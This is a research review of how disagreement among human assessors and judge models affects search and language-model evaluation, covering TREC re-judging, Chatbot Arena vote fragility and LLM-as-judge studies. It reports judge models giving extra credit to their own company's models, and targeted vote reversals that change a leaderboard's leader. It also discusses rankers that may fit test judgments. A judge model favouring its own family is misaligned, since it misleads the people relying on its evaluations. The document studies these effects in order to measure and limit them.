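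Agreement among workers carries some information about whether they are right. At the National Archives, the workers' scores were further from the expert's on queries where the workers disagreed more with one another. In the 2014 Web Track sample, the researchers sided with the crowd on 37% of disputed documents when three of the five workers had opposed NIST, and on 58% when all five had. They therefore still judged the unanimous crowd wrong on about two in five of those documents. Agreement between the crowd and NIST also varied widely by topic. On five of the 50 topics, they agreed on fewer than half of the documents, so an average of 80% can include topics on which one of them misunderstood the question.

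### Fatigue, time of day and the first label

Even trained workers' judgments vary with their working conditions. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed labels that Microsoft had collected for its search engine, Bing. The workers who graded web pages were paid by the hour, had passed a test, and were checked regularly. In April 2021 one of Bing's quality scores, which normally moved by about 0.1 points a day, fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. Collecting new labels brought it back to normal. The researchers suspected that the cause was a religious festival that had begun at the same time, because the biggest changes were mostly in countries where many people observed it.

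On a 100-point scale, workers gave scores almost 4 points below average in the early hours of the morning and almost 3 points above average around midday. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so if workers grade one version's results at night and the other's around midday, the time of day could determine which version scores higher. The effect mostly cancels out if the same workers grade both versions at the same time.

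Workers also became slightly more generous as they tired, by about 1 point an hour, and their scores became more alike. They spent less time on each page, which suggests that they were checking less carefully. The first label of a session influenced the next few, though the effect disappeared after roughly ten labels. Workers who started with "perfect" were 47% more likely than usual to give that label again, and those who started with "bad" were 9% more likely to repeat it.

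To reduce this anchoring, Thomas and colleagues recommend mixing queries within a session. *Crowd vs. Expert*, however, found that on 370 documents, workers who finished one topic before starting another agreed with NIST 78.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those who switched between topics. Staying with a topic probably helps workers apply a consistent standard. It also matches how NIST's assessors work, so some of the extra agreement could come from shared habits. If workers do stay with one topic, showing each worker the documents in a different random order would at least keep anchoring from favouring the same documents every time.

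All of these effects were small compared with the differences between individual workers. After adjusting for the number of labels already given in a session, the Bing workers' baseline scores ranged from 7 to 79 points, so one worker could label a page "fair" that another would label "excellent".

### Choosing the better of two documents

One way around this is to ask workers which of two documents is better. A generous worker would score both documents higher, so generosity cancels out in the comparison, and most of the effect of fatigue or time of day should too. Two people can disagree about how good a page must be to count as relevant and still agree on which of two pages is better. These comparisons are the closest equivalent in search to preference labels.

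In 2008, Ben Carterette and colleagues found evidence that comparisons are easier for assessors than absolute judgments. In *Assessing Top-k Preferences* (2021), Charles Clarke and colleagues describe comparisons as faster and more consistent than grades, and say they can separate documents that would get the same grade.

A pool of 200 documents needs only 200 absolute judgments but contains 19,900 pairs to compare. If workers' choices were perfectly consistent, sorting could order the pool with about 1,500 comparisons, but each would still have to be much quicker than an absolute judgment to save money. Clarke and colleagues reduced the cost by having crowd workers find and order only the best few documents for each topic. This suits measures that depend mostly on the top of the ranking.

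Yang (2019), in *Improving the Reliability and Robustness of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, limited the number of comparisons in another way. Workers received groups of eight documents, arranged into 12 pairs so that each document appeared three times. For each pair, they chose the better document, rated the relevance of both and estimated how much more relevant one was than the other. Not allowing ties produces a finer ordering than grades do, but when two documents are equally good, the choice between them is arbitrary and the recorded judgment doesn't show that. Preference labels that force a choice have the same weakness.

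Comparisons also introduce a bias that single judgments don't have, because workers tend to favour the page on the left. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained workers two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other a neon green one that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% of workers preferred it, and when it was on the right, 21% did. Experienced workers, who gave more than 50,000 labels on about 5,000 pairs of pages, favoured the left side by only about 2%, but that is still enough to affect a close comparison.

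Showing each system on the left half the time removes this bias from the comparison of systems but does not correct the individual labels. If the green page appears on the left for half the workers, its overall share is 26.5%, halfway between the two results, but some workers still chose it only because of its position. An evaluation that counts votes for each system can still be accurate with such labels, as long as they favour neither system on average. A reward model trained with one label per pair learns from them, although swapping the sides prevents them from consistently favouring one kind of answer.

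Who makes the comparison also matters. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Chouldechova and Mease showed people at Google two pages of results side by side. The people who had written the queries chose the better page more reliably than those who had not. Comparing two pages may cancel out a person's generosity, but the person still has to know what the searcher wanted. An annotator who labels answers to somebody else's prompt has the same disadvantage as a person who judges results for somebody else's query.

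## The 2025 re-judging of TREC Deep Learning 2019

The assessors in Voorhees's experiments had a written account of what each searcher wanted, but many newer test collections give assessors only the query. One of these, DL'19, comes from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, and researchers use it heavily to compare modern search systems. Parry and colleagues counted 32 citations of it at two conferences in 2024. They re-judged it to find out whether Voorhees's result still holds.

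| | TREC-4 and TREC-6 | DL'19 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Title, description and narrative, about 88 words in all | A search query, about 8 words |
| Average document | About 550 words | About 30 words |
| Grades of relevance | 2 | 4 |
| Main measure | Mean average precision | nDCG of the top ten results |

Each difference could make rankings less stable. Assessors who see only a query have to guess its purpose, short passages often lack context, and four grades give assessors more ways to disagree. A measure computed only on the top ten results also depends on fewer judgments.

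The systems have changed too. Older lexical systems, such as those using the standard formula BM25, match the query's words against the document's, while neural rankers learn from examples what a relevant passage looks like. Many learn by distillation, in which a model imitates the output of a stronger one, and researchers may pick that stronger model because it did well on DL'19. The opinions of NIST's assessors could therefore influence new systems even if nobody trains on the relevance judgments directly. They could not have influenced the runs in Voorhees's experiments, which teams submitted before the assessors started work. This possible influence makes DL'19 a closer parallel to reward models, whose scores directly shape the policy.

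### Eight new assessors

According to *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020), participants received 200 queries and NIST chose 43 of them for judging, partly for budget reasons. Parry and colleagues assigned each of the 43 to two new assessors from a group of eight retrieval academics. Each pair re-judged every passage that NIST's assessor had graded at least "related", plus a sample of the passages graded not relevant, 100 per assessor. Each person judged 1,125 passages on average. They saw NIST's descriptions of the grades but not the original grades.

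In a pilot on ten topics, the new assessors gave the top grade to 12% of passages, while NIST's assessors had given it to under 2%. The new assessors were unsure of the boundaries between grades. In the main study, they upgraded 13% of the rejected passages in their sample, mostly by one grade. They did not see the other rejected passages, so, as in TREC-4, the test was somewhat easier than re-judging every passage would have been.

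These are the agreement figures, averaged over the 43 topics:

| | NIST's assessor with the new assessors | The two new assessors with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, two grades | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Kappa, two grades | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Kappa, four grades | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The gap in overlap is probably exaggerated, because the first figure seems to require three people to agree and the second only two. Kappa compares two people at a time and shows a smaller gap. All the kappas would probably be higher for the whole pool, since the sample left out many documents that were easy to reject.

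Parry and colleagues report an overlap of 0.15 on four grades, but this is probably a copying error, because their detailed results list identical numbers for four-grade overlap and four-grade kappa. On two grades, the assessors agreed about as well as those at TREC-4.

The ranking of systems stayed mostly the same. With only the new assessors' judgments, the mean tau with the official ranking was 0.879, so about 6% of system pairs changed order. When NIST's original assessor was one of three possible choices for each topic, as in Voorhees's TREC-4 design, some topics kept their official judgments and tau was 0.897. The 0.879 is close to the 0.89 from TREC-6, where every topic also got a new assessor.

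Parry and colleagues conclude that disagreement between assessors does not affect system rankings. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since tau was just below the conventional threshold of 0.9. Still, the rankings were about as stable as in TREC-6, even though the assessors had much less information to work from.

### Different searchers behind the same query

One of the worst disagreements was over the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". Dysarthria is difficulty speaking caused by poor muscle control. One assessor imagined someone whose sibling has cerebral palsy and who wants to know how the condition will affect them. The other imagined a medical reader who knows the definitions and needs only the link between the types of dysarthria and cerebral palsy. The first assessor's grades were spread much like those in the rest of the pool, while the second rejected nearly everything.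 Kappa for the query was 0.06, hardly better than chance.

As a made-up example, suppose system X returns two passages about living with dysarthria and then one that lists its types. System Y returns the same three passages with the list first. The first assessor might give the passages about living with dysarthria 3 points each and the list 2, so X scores an nDCG of 1.00 and Y 0.95. The second might give the list 3 points and the other two 0, so X scores 0.63 and Y 1.00. Changing the assessor for this one query would change the difference between the systems' mean scores over 43 topics by about 0.01.

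People can also disagree when they imagine the same searcher. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both assessors thought the searcher wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to the city, and reserved the top grade for passages that gave it briefly. But one accepted passages that only said the airport was near Paris, and the other rejected most of them. Kappa was 0.08. Defining each grade for this query might have settled the disagreement, but describing the searcher would not have.

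Parry and colleagues then tested written narratives, which are short accounts of what the searcher wants and what counts as relevant. They took three queries on which agreement had been low, middling and high, and wrote down two narratives for each. Four of the eight assessors worked from one narrative and four from the other, and everyone judged the same passages. The kappas they plot for each pair of assessors average out as follows:

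| Earlier agreement on the query | Pairs with the same narrative | Pairs with different narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Middling | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Sharing a narrative raised agreement slightly on two queries and not at all on the third. Parry and colleagues are more positive about narratives, reporting that kappa within the two groups was 24% and 46% higher on the middling query than on the difficult one (the plotted values suggest larger differences). But this compares one query with another, and the experiment had no group without a narrative. The numbers better support their other conclusion, that the ambiguity of the query's wording matters most, whichever narrative the assessors have. Three queries are too few to establish how much a good narrative can help.

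### Which systems changed rank

Most of the lexical systems kept their places under the new judgments. The neural systems from 2019 moved more, in both directions, but without significant differences. The largest changes were among language-model rankers and systems distilled from them:

- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell significantly when it re-ordered the results of BM25. It was more stable when it re-ordered the results of ColBERT, a neural system with a better initial ranking.
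- RankZephyr, a smaller language model that learned from larger ones, often rose.
- Set-Encoder, a neural ranker that compares passages with one another, generally fell.
- Smaller models trained on relevance labels, or on a mixture of labels and other models' output, tended to rise.

Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems have become fitted to the particular opinions in the official judgments. If so, one would expect modern systems to fall as a group when other people judge the passages, but some fell and others rose. RankZephyr rose even though it is distilled from a language model. Set-Encoder generally declined, but MonoELECTRA, which learned from the same kinds of model, did not.

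GPT-4o's results are the clearest evidence against this explanation. Its rank depended on which system had supplied the passages, even though any exposure to DL'19 during training was the same in both tests. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so GPT-4o may well have seen the judgments, but that alone can't explain the difference in rank.

For GPT-4o, Parry and colleagues propose position bias instead. GPT-4o works as a list-wise ranker, which reads a query with a list of passages and writes out a new order. Such rankers tend to favour passages near the start of the list. *ResRank* (2026) reports that reversing BM25's order lowered a list-wise ranker's average by more than 6 points out of 100 on BEIR, a set of retrieval benchmarks from different fields. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) reports that even rankers designed to resist the bias do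 worse when the relevant passages don't come first. RankZephyr's training included steps to reduce the bias, which is consistent with its rise.

Position bias is real, but it explains a low score better than a fall in rank. Researchers score the same GPT-4o output with both sets of judgments, so a poor order should hurt it under both. Position bias could cause a fall only if NIST's assessors also rated the passages that BM25 places first more highly than the new academic assessors did. That is possible, because BM25 favours passages that repeat the query's words and the academics may have been stricter about them, but Parry and colleagues did not test it.

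Chance may explain much of the rest. Among the leading systems, GPT-4o scored 0.78 and RankZephyr 0.75 when both re-ordered ColBERT's results, with margins of error of 0.06 and 0.07. Three queries like the one on dysarthria could close that gap. Because several systems scored so close together, a small change in score can also move one of them many places in the ranking.

The significance tests on rank changes compare the official order with many combinations of the new judgments. These combinations all come from the same two new assessors per topic and the same 43 topics. If the tests treated them as independent observations, they overstated the certainty of the changes.

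A fall in rank also doesn't show that the official judgments were at fault. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues argue in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (2026) that when two evaluations disagree, researchers can't call either one wrong without testing both against what real searchers value. That is difficult with DL'19 because the queries came from Bing's logs, and neither NIST's assessors nor the academics had typed them.

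The evidence for fitting is therefore weak, though the idea is reasonable and researchers could test it. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) describes a suitable design. It trains two versions of a teacher model, one of them on data that includes the test judgments, and then trains a student on each teacher's scores. If the contaminated teacher's student led only under NIST's judgments and not under new assessors', it would have learned the opinions of NIST's assessors. If it led under both, it would have learned something about relevance that other people share.

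Rankers can also be checked on new queries. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) tests them on DL'19 and on queries that no model could have seen before May 2025. A system that does worse on the new queries may have memorised old answers, or the new queries may be harder, so this check can't isolate the effect of one assessor's opinions.

### The human ceiling

Parry and colleagues also asked how well a person would do as a search system. They sorted each topic's passages by the new assessors' grades and scored the resulting list against NIST's judgments. The nDCG for the top ten passages was 0.81 when they sorted by the average of the two assessors' grades, 0.76 when they used the lower grade, and 0.79 when they used the higher.

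Like Voorhees with the TREC-4 judgments, they treated agreement between people as a practical upper limit, and suggested that a system scoring above 0.81 might be fitted to the official labels. They knew of no system that had scored that high, but GPT-4o with ColBERT reached 0.80 when they ignored unjudged passages. BM25 scored 0.51.

The limit has a margin of error of 0.05, so it could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.86. The assessors also had an easier task than the systems, because they ranked a small set made up largely of passages that NIST had already accepted, while the systems had to search 8.8 million passages. This raises the human score and probably explains much of the assessors' lead in recall in the top 100 (0.86, against 0.67 for the best systems).

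However, two people are a small panel. If some of their disagreement with NIST is random, averaging the grades of eight people might bring the list closer to NIST's judgments and raise the ceiling. A system trained on labels from many people could in principle exceed 0.81 in the same way, without having learned any one assessor's quirks. A score of 0.85 would be a reason to re-judge the system's results, but not proof that it was overfitted.

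### When a test collection expires

Parry and colleagues conclude that a test collection can expire once the best systems reach this ceiling, because a higher score may no longer mean a better system. DL'19 seems to have reached that point for the leading systems, though it can still show that they are far better than BM25.

A collection can also expire because new systems find passages that nobody has judged. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, describe this on DL'19 with a ranker that writes out its reasoning before it decides. NIST had judged 96% of the top-ten passages from an older ranker, RankLLaMA, but only 82% of those from the largest version of Rank1. The researchers then judged the missing passages, along with those that any of the compared models had apparently got wrong:

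| Ranker | nDCG with official judgments | nDCG after re-judging |
|---|---|---|
| MonoT5 3B | 0.720 | 0.748 |
| RankLLaMA 13B | 0.772 | 0.769 |
| Rank1 7B | 0.661 | 0.786 |
| Rank1 32B | 0.660 | 0.801 |

Both versions of Rank1 moved from below their rivals to above them. The size of the reversal is doubtful because the team judged its own system, as the two teams in Gull's test had done. The team also rechecked the models' apparent mistakes but not their apparent successes, which helps whichever model had the most apparent mistakes. Even so, the official scores were unfair to Rank1, because they counted nearly a fifth of its top results as wrong even though no one had read them.

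Missing judgments can't explain the rank changes that Parry and colleagues found, because their assessors re-judged only passages from the original pool. Missing judgments are a separate reason to distrust small differences on DL'19, and re-judging the same passages would not fix that problem.

TREC's organisers had a related problem with the 2021 Deep Learning collection, which had so many relevant passages per query that pooling missed many of them. NIST discourages its use. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the corpus had included ten Bing results for each test query in earlier years, so the organisers switched to queries that had not contributed to it. They expected fewer relevant passages per query, which would let the same budget cover a larger share of them, and they were more confident that later researchers could reuse the resulting collection.

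## Ranking language models with different judges

Researchers can score a new search system with the stored judgments in a test collection, but a language model writes a new answer every time, so old labels don't cover it. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public comparison of language models, therefore collects new votes from visitors. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the site and labelled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can vote for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards.

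### How votes become a ranking

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that reward models use. It gives each language model a single score, whereas a reward model scores every answer. Arena finds the scores that best fit the recorded votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and sorts the models by score. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each win rate implies a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.405, so A's score is about 0.81 higher than C's. The formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

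Each score averages over many voters and prompts, much as a search system's score averages over topics. One widely studied release of Arena data has 57,477 votes on 64 models, or about 1,800 votes per model. With that many votes, chance shifts a model's win rate by about 1.2 percentage points, and one voter's unusual preferences have little effect on it.

The formula assumes that a single score per model determines the odds of every match. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, probably because people compare near-copies on the few details where they differ. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. So the order can be right even when the gaps between scores are wrong, which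 is fine for a leaderboard but less so for training that uses the scores.

### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In the release with 57,477 votes, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the model that moved up had lost to a far weaker one (ranked 43rd or 45th). Such upsets have the most influence in the Bradley-Terry model, where a loss with a predicted probability of 10% pulls a score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even match.

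Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other data:

| Data | Who decided the winner | Removals that change first place | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| NBA basketball | The final score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| MT-bench | Judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

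MT-bench compares six models on 80 carefully designed questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and questions make it more robust. The expert annotators are probably not the main reason, because MT-bench is also far more robust than Arena when a judge model does the labelling. The basketball result also shows that a ranking can be this fragile even when nobody disagrees about who won. The fragile rankings most likely share a very close race for first place, and Huang and colleagues find that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores.

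These tests also pick the votes that would change the ranking most. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) compared targeted changes with random ones. Reversing three chosen Arena votes changed the leader, but reversing 30 chosen votes lowered Kendall's tau for the whole leaderboard only to about 0.985, which means roughly 15 of 2,016 model pairs were out of order. The same number of random changes had almost no effect. Requiring the new order to be statistically clear raised the number of changes needed about 13-fold on average.

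Larger amounts of random error can change the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with coin flips moved two models by up to five ranks. Rankings also depend on which models are included. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed one influential model and all its matches, which made up 6.2% of the Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

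A leaderboard built from votes is therefore about as stable as a TREC ranking, in that the broad order is reliable but the order of models with similar scores is not. However, removing or reversing a few votes is a milder change than replacing the judge for every comparison.

### Five judge models and one set of votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) used 4,000 Arena comparisons, or "battles", among nine models from 2025. One visitor had voted on each battle, and they left out battles where the vote was a tie. Five judge models from three companies then judged every battle twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If a judge model preferred a different answer after the swap, the result counted as a tie.

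The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. They expected low agreement on single battles (a median kappa below 0.6) but stable rankings (a median tau above 0.8), as in the search experiments. Only the first prediction came true. Median kappa was 0.217 and median tau 0.667:

| Judge model | Company | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs in opposite order (of 36) | Extra credit for its own company's models |
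|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | +0.101 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | +0.072 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | −0.104 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | −0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | +0.155 |
| Majority of the five | – | 0.267 | 0.778 | 4 | – |

The last column shows how much higher each judge model scored its own company's models than voters did, with a win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The judges' majority vote did worse than either of the two best judge models alone.

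The kappas make the judge models look slightly worse than they are, because every tie counts as a disagreement. The judge models declared ties in 12% to 22% of battles, while voters in this sample never did. GPT-6 Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its poor result.

Han and Kim then asked whether random disagreement could have produced these rankings. They simulated judges with the same rates of ties and agreement as the real ones, but placed the disagreements at random. Every observed tau fell within the range that 95% of the simulations produced. They conclude that nine systems are too few to distinguish random disagreement from directional error using tau. Swapping two adjacent systems changes tau by 0.056, so a few chance swaps look much like a bias.

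Their other results do point to directional error for some judges. If the disagreement were random, more verdicts would bring a judge closer to the voters' choice. Yet on the 23 pairs of models where voters' preferences were clearest, Opus failed to settle on the voters' winner in eight, Sonnet in six and Luna in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Haiku and Flash-Lite settled on it within 25 verdicts in 22 of the 23. Individual voters were less consistent than these two judges, and for eight of the pairs it took at least 50 of their votes to settle on the winner.

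Each Arena battle has only one vote, so the most useful comparison, between two human rankings, is missing. The TREC experiments collected a second set of judgments from people, which showed how much human rankings differ. If a second visitor had voted on each of the 4,000 battles, the new human ranking would probably also have differed from the first, but nobody knows by how much. A tau of 0.889 may be close to the best any judge could achieve on these data.

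### Gaps, numbers of systems and kinds of task

The nine models were also closely matched. Voters had no statistically clear preference in ten of the 33 pairs that Han and Kim compared directly. A judge who flipped a coin for those ten pairs and got all the others right would reverse about five, which gives a tau of 0.72. Near-ties alone could therefore explain most of the fall in tau for a typical judge model, but not all of it. Opus and Sonnet each clearly contradicted the voters on two pairs where the voters had a clear preference, and Luna did so on seven. Han and Kim also cite Brocai and Becker, who found that disagreement in ranking texts concentrates on pairs of similar quality.

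In *LLMEval-Fair*, a project that tests language models on Chinese university exam questions, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three judge models from different companies score 13 models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings was 0.69 to 0.78, only slightly better than the median in Han and Kim's study. At those values, two judges ordered about 9 to 12 of the 78 pairs of models differently. The paper describes the consistency as high, based on Spearman correlations of at least 0.847 for the same rankings.

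The judges in LLMEval-Fair had a reference answer for every question, and they agreed much more on single answers, with weighted kappas of 0.54 to 0.65. Having a known answer evidently makes individual scores more reliable. It didn't make the ranking equally reliable, probably because the models were so close. In the project's main results, the models in second to seventh place are within 1.6 points of each other on a 100-point scale. On 100 questions, a judge can close that gap by scoring five answers one point higher.

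Tau depends less on the number of systems than on how far apart they are. Adding systems makes tau less variable, but raises it only if the added systems are easy to tell apart. A TREC evaluation with 74 runs includes many weak ones that rank near the bottom whichever assessor's judgments are used, while a comparison of nine leading language models has few pairs that are so easy to order. Someone checking whether a new model is slightly better than its rival should expect stability closer to that of the nine-model comparison, even if the leaderboard has hundreds of entries.

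### Judge models for relevance judgments

Human relevance judgments are slow and expensive, which gives search researchers a strong practical reason to use judge models. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, note that the 86,000 pooled documents of TREC-8 took more than 700 hours to judge and cost about $15,000. They had GPT-3.5 re-judge all 10,828 passages from the 2021 Deep Learning track for $111.90, or about one cent each, compared with 25 cents for a human label on a similar task. A judge model also doesn't get tired or bored, and it can work in many languages. Faggioli and colleagues add that earlier documents don't affect its judgments, though this is true only if it judges each document separately.

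GPT-3.5 agreed poorly with the human assessors, with a kappa of 0.26. It judged relevant only 42% of the passages that the assessors had judged relevant. The same run ranked first with both sets of judgments, but only 65% of the pairs of runs differed significantly in mean average precision with GPT-3.5's judgments, compared with 72% with the assessors'.

Newer models do better at ranking search systems. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models different roles to see how much the ranking of systems depends on the judge's point of view. The roles were someone close to the searcher's need, an expert in the subject, someone from an unrelated field, a checker of evidence and a professional search rater. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", the person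 from an unrelated field was a nightclub interior designer. The models judged documents from two TREC collections, one from 2020 with 54 short queries and one from 2024 with 86 longer ones.

For the four stronger judge models, tau with the human ranking stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 in every role, similar to the agreement when one group of human assessors replaces another. The smallest Llama model was much less stable. On the 2020 collection, its tau was 0.90 with the standard instructions but 0.63 when it acted as the evidence checker, and one search system moved 32 places.

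Tau was again high despite changes near the top of the ranking. When GPT-4o acted as a professional rater on the 2020 collection, tau was 0.87, but a measure that gives most weight to the leading systems was only 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The design also limits how much the judges could disagree. All of them read the same short summaries written by GPT-4o, so an omission in a summary affected every judge. A judge model may also keep most of its tendencies when its role changes, for example from teacher to nightclub designer.

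### When the judge resembles the system

Ian Soboroff of NIST argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) against using models to create relevance judgments, even if they agree well with people. He reasons that judging and searching are the same problem, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were the best available judge, people would use it as the search system. The judgments also limit the performance that can be measured, because a system that improves on the judge will lose points for finding good documents that the judge rejects.

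The ceiling is a less serious problem than mistakes shared by the judge and a system, which can put a worse system first. As a simplified example, suppose a judge model is right about 90% of documents, system A about 95% and system B about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. A then agrees with the judge on 86% of documents (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10) and B on 74%. A's score is too low, but A still ranks above B. Now add system C, built on the same model as the judge. It repeats all the judge's mistakes and makes others on a further 5% of documents, so it is right about only 85% of them, but it agrees with the judge on 95% and ranks first.

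So a judge can rank systems that are better than itself, as long as no system shares its mistakes more than the others do. If one does, the evaluation is circular, because it rewards that system for resembling the judge. Human judgments also have a ceiling, but a person's mistakes are less likely to match those of a particular system. Soboroff considers it certain that developers will also use the judging model inside the systems it judges, which would make C the normal case.

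He accepts one solution, which is to give the judge information the systems lack, for example by training it on human relevance judgments for the same topics. Faggioli and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that the judge can be a larger model than a search system could practically run. Both measures help, though a small model distilled from the larger one could still make the same mistakes.

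Circularity is harder to demonstrate in real data than in an example. In Han and Kim's study, Opus and Sonnet ranked an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, fourth of the nine, while voters ranked it seventh. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because OpenAI's Luna gave Anthropic's models even more extra credit (+0.245) and Anthropic's Haiku marked them down. Flash-Lite's preference for Google's models is also weak evidence, because Haiku favoured them nearly as much (+0.126). These judge models may have rewarded qualities in the answers that voters cared less about, or applied the voters' own taste more consistently.

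LLMEval-Fair tested for the same bias and found it negligible. Each judge model's average score for its own family was within 0.12 of the three judges' mean, on a scale from 0 to 3. But 0.12 equals 4 points out of 100, more than twice the gap between second and seventh place in the main results. The test also doesn't show whether a judge gave higher scores to every model or only to its own family. A better test would subtract how far each judge's scores for the other models were above the mean.

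### Agreement without accuracy

Without human labels, researchers often check one judge model against another, but Han and Kim's results show how little this can prove. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, yet on the 23 pairs with a clear human winner they reached the same 22 correct conclusions and the same wrong one, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. The check was useful only with Luna. Haiku or Flash-Lite confirmed eight of Luna's conclusions, seven of them correct, but requiring this confirmation left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which the voter agreed with twelve judge models only 60.6% of the time on battles where the models were unanimous.

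The voter may have been the one who chose badly. A study of the Thai bar examination has a clearer example. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three trained examiners and a set of judge models the same 15 essay answers, official grading rules and model solutions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle several judges and numerical scores. Alpha was 0.77 among three leading judge models and 0.36 among the examiners.

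The higher agreement among the judge models doesn't necessarily mean they were better graders. On two of the three questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. The whole difference came from the third question, mostly from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The grading rules don't cover that case. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two considered it good and gave 6 to 8. The three judge models identified the missing citation every time and still gave 5.5 to 7.

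Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tried 26 judge models of different sizes and from different companies. Twenty-two scored these answers in or near the majority's range, three fell between the two readings, and one came close to the strict examiner without consistently matching that examiner's scores. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. But the scores clearly show that the examiners disagreed about the standard, which more careful reading would not resolve.

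If the strict examiner is right, nearly all the judge models are wrong in the same way, and their high alpha doesn't reveal the error. Choosing a judge model by its agreement with a panel of examiners makes this worse. A model that shared the strict reading would agree less with the panel's average and would tend to be rejected, so the remaining models would agree with one another even more.

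## Training a classifier or ranker on another assessor's labels

The experiments described so far used relevance judgments to score finished systems. Search researchers also use relevance judgments to train systems, and they have been less sure that disagreement is harmless in training. NIST's *Assessor Opinions*, a slide about question answering, says that assessors will never fully agree, but that the effect of errors on training is still a concern.

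### Document review in lawsuits

This matters in US civil lawsuits, where each side can request documents on a given subject and the other side has to find them, often among hundreds of thousands of emails. A senior attorney certifies the result to the court. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, calls this attorney the topic authority, because only the attorney's idea of relevance counts. Traditionally, a team of junior attorneys reads the documents. In the newer method, people label some of the documents, train a classifier on those labels and use it to sort the rest.

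A TREC assessor and a topic's author may both be right when they disagree, but Webber counts a junior attorney's disagreement with the topic authority as an error, one that may lead the client to hand over the wrong documents. Such errors seem to be common. Webber cites a real case in which two new teams of lawyers repeated the original review. Their kappas with the original were 0.16 and 0.15, and their kappa with each other was 0.24.

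More detailed instructions did not consistently improve agreement in Webber's own small experiment. Two high-school interns judged emails for one topic, first from a one-sentence request and then from five pages of guidelines written by the topic authority. With the guidelines, one intern's kappa with the authority's decisions rose from 0.45 to 0.56 and the other's fell from 0.71 to 0.64. Webber suggests that people may find it easier to convey their idea of relevance to an algorithm through examples than to another person through instructions. This only works if the topic authority labels the examples, which is expensive when the authority is a senior attorney.

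### Learning an order and learning a cut-off

Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, compared classifiers trained on the authoritative assessor's labels with classifiers trained on another assessor's labels, and evaluated both by the authoritative assessor's standard. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani (2015), in *On the Effects of Low-Quality Training Data on Information Extraction*, describe these two assessors as a known expert and a junior.

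A classifier gives each document a score. People can set a cut-off and accept everything above it, or read the documents in order of score and stop when they have found enough. Webber and Pickens found that training on the other assessor's labels made the yes-or-no decisions significantly worse but harmed the ranking less. Readers had to go 25% deeper into the ranking on average to find as many relevant documents as they would with the authority's labels, for example reading about 12,500 documents instead of 10,000.

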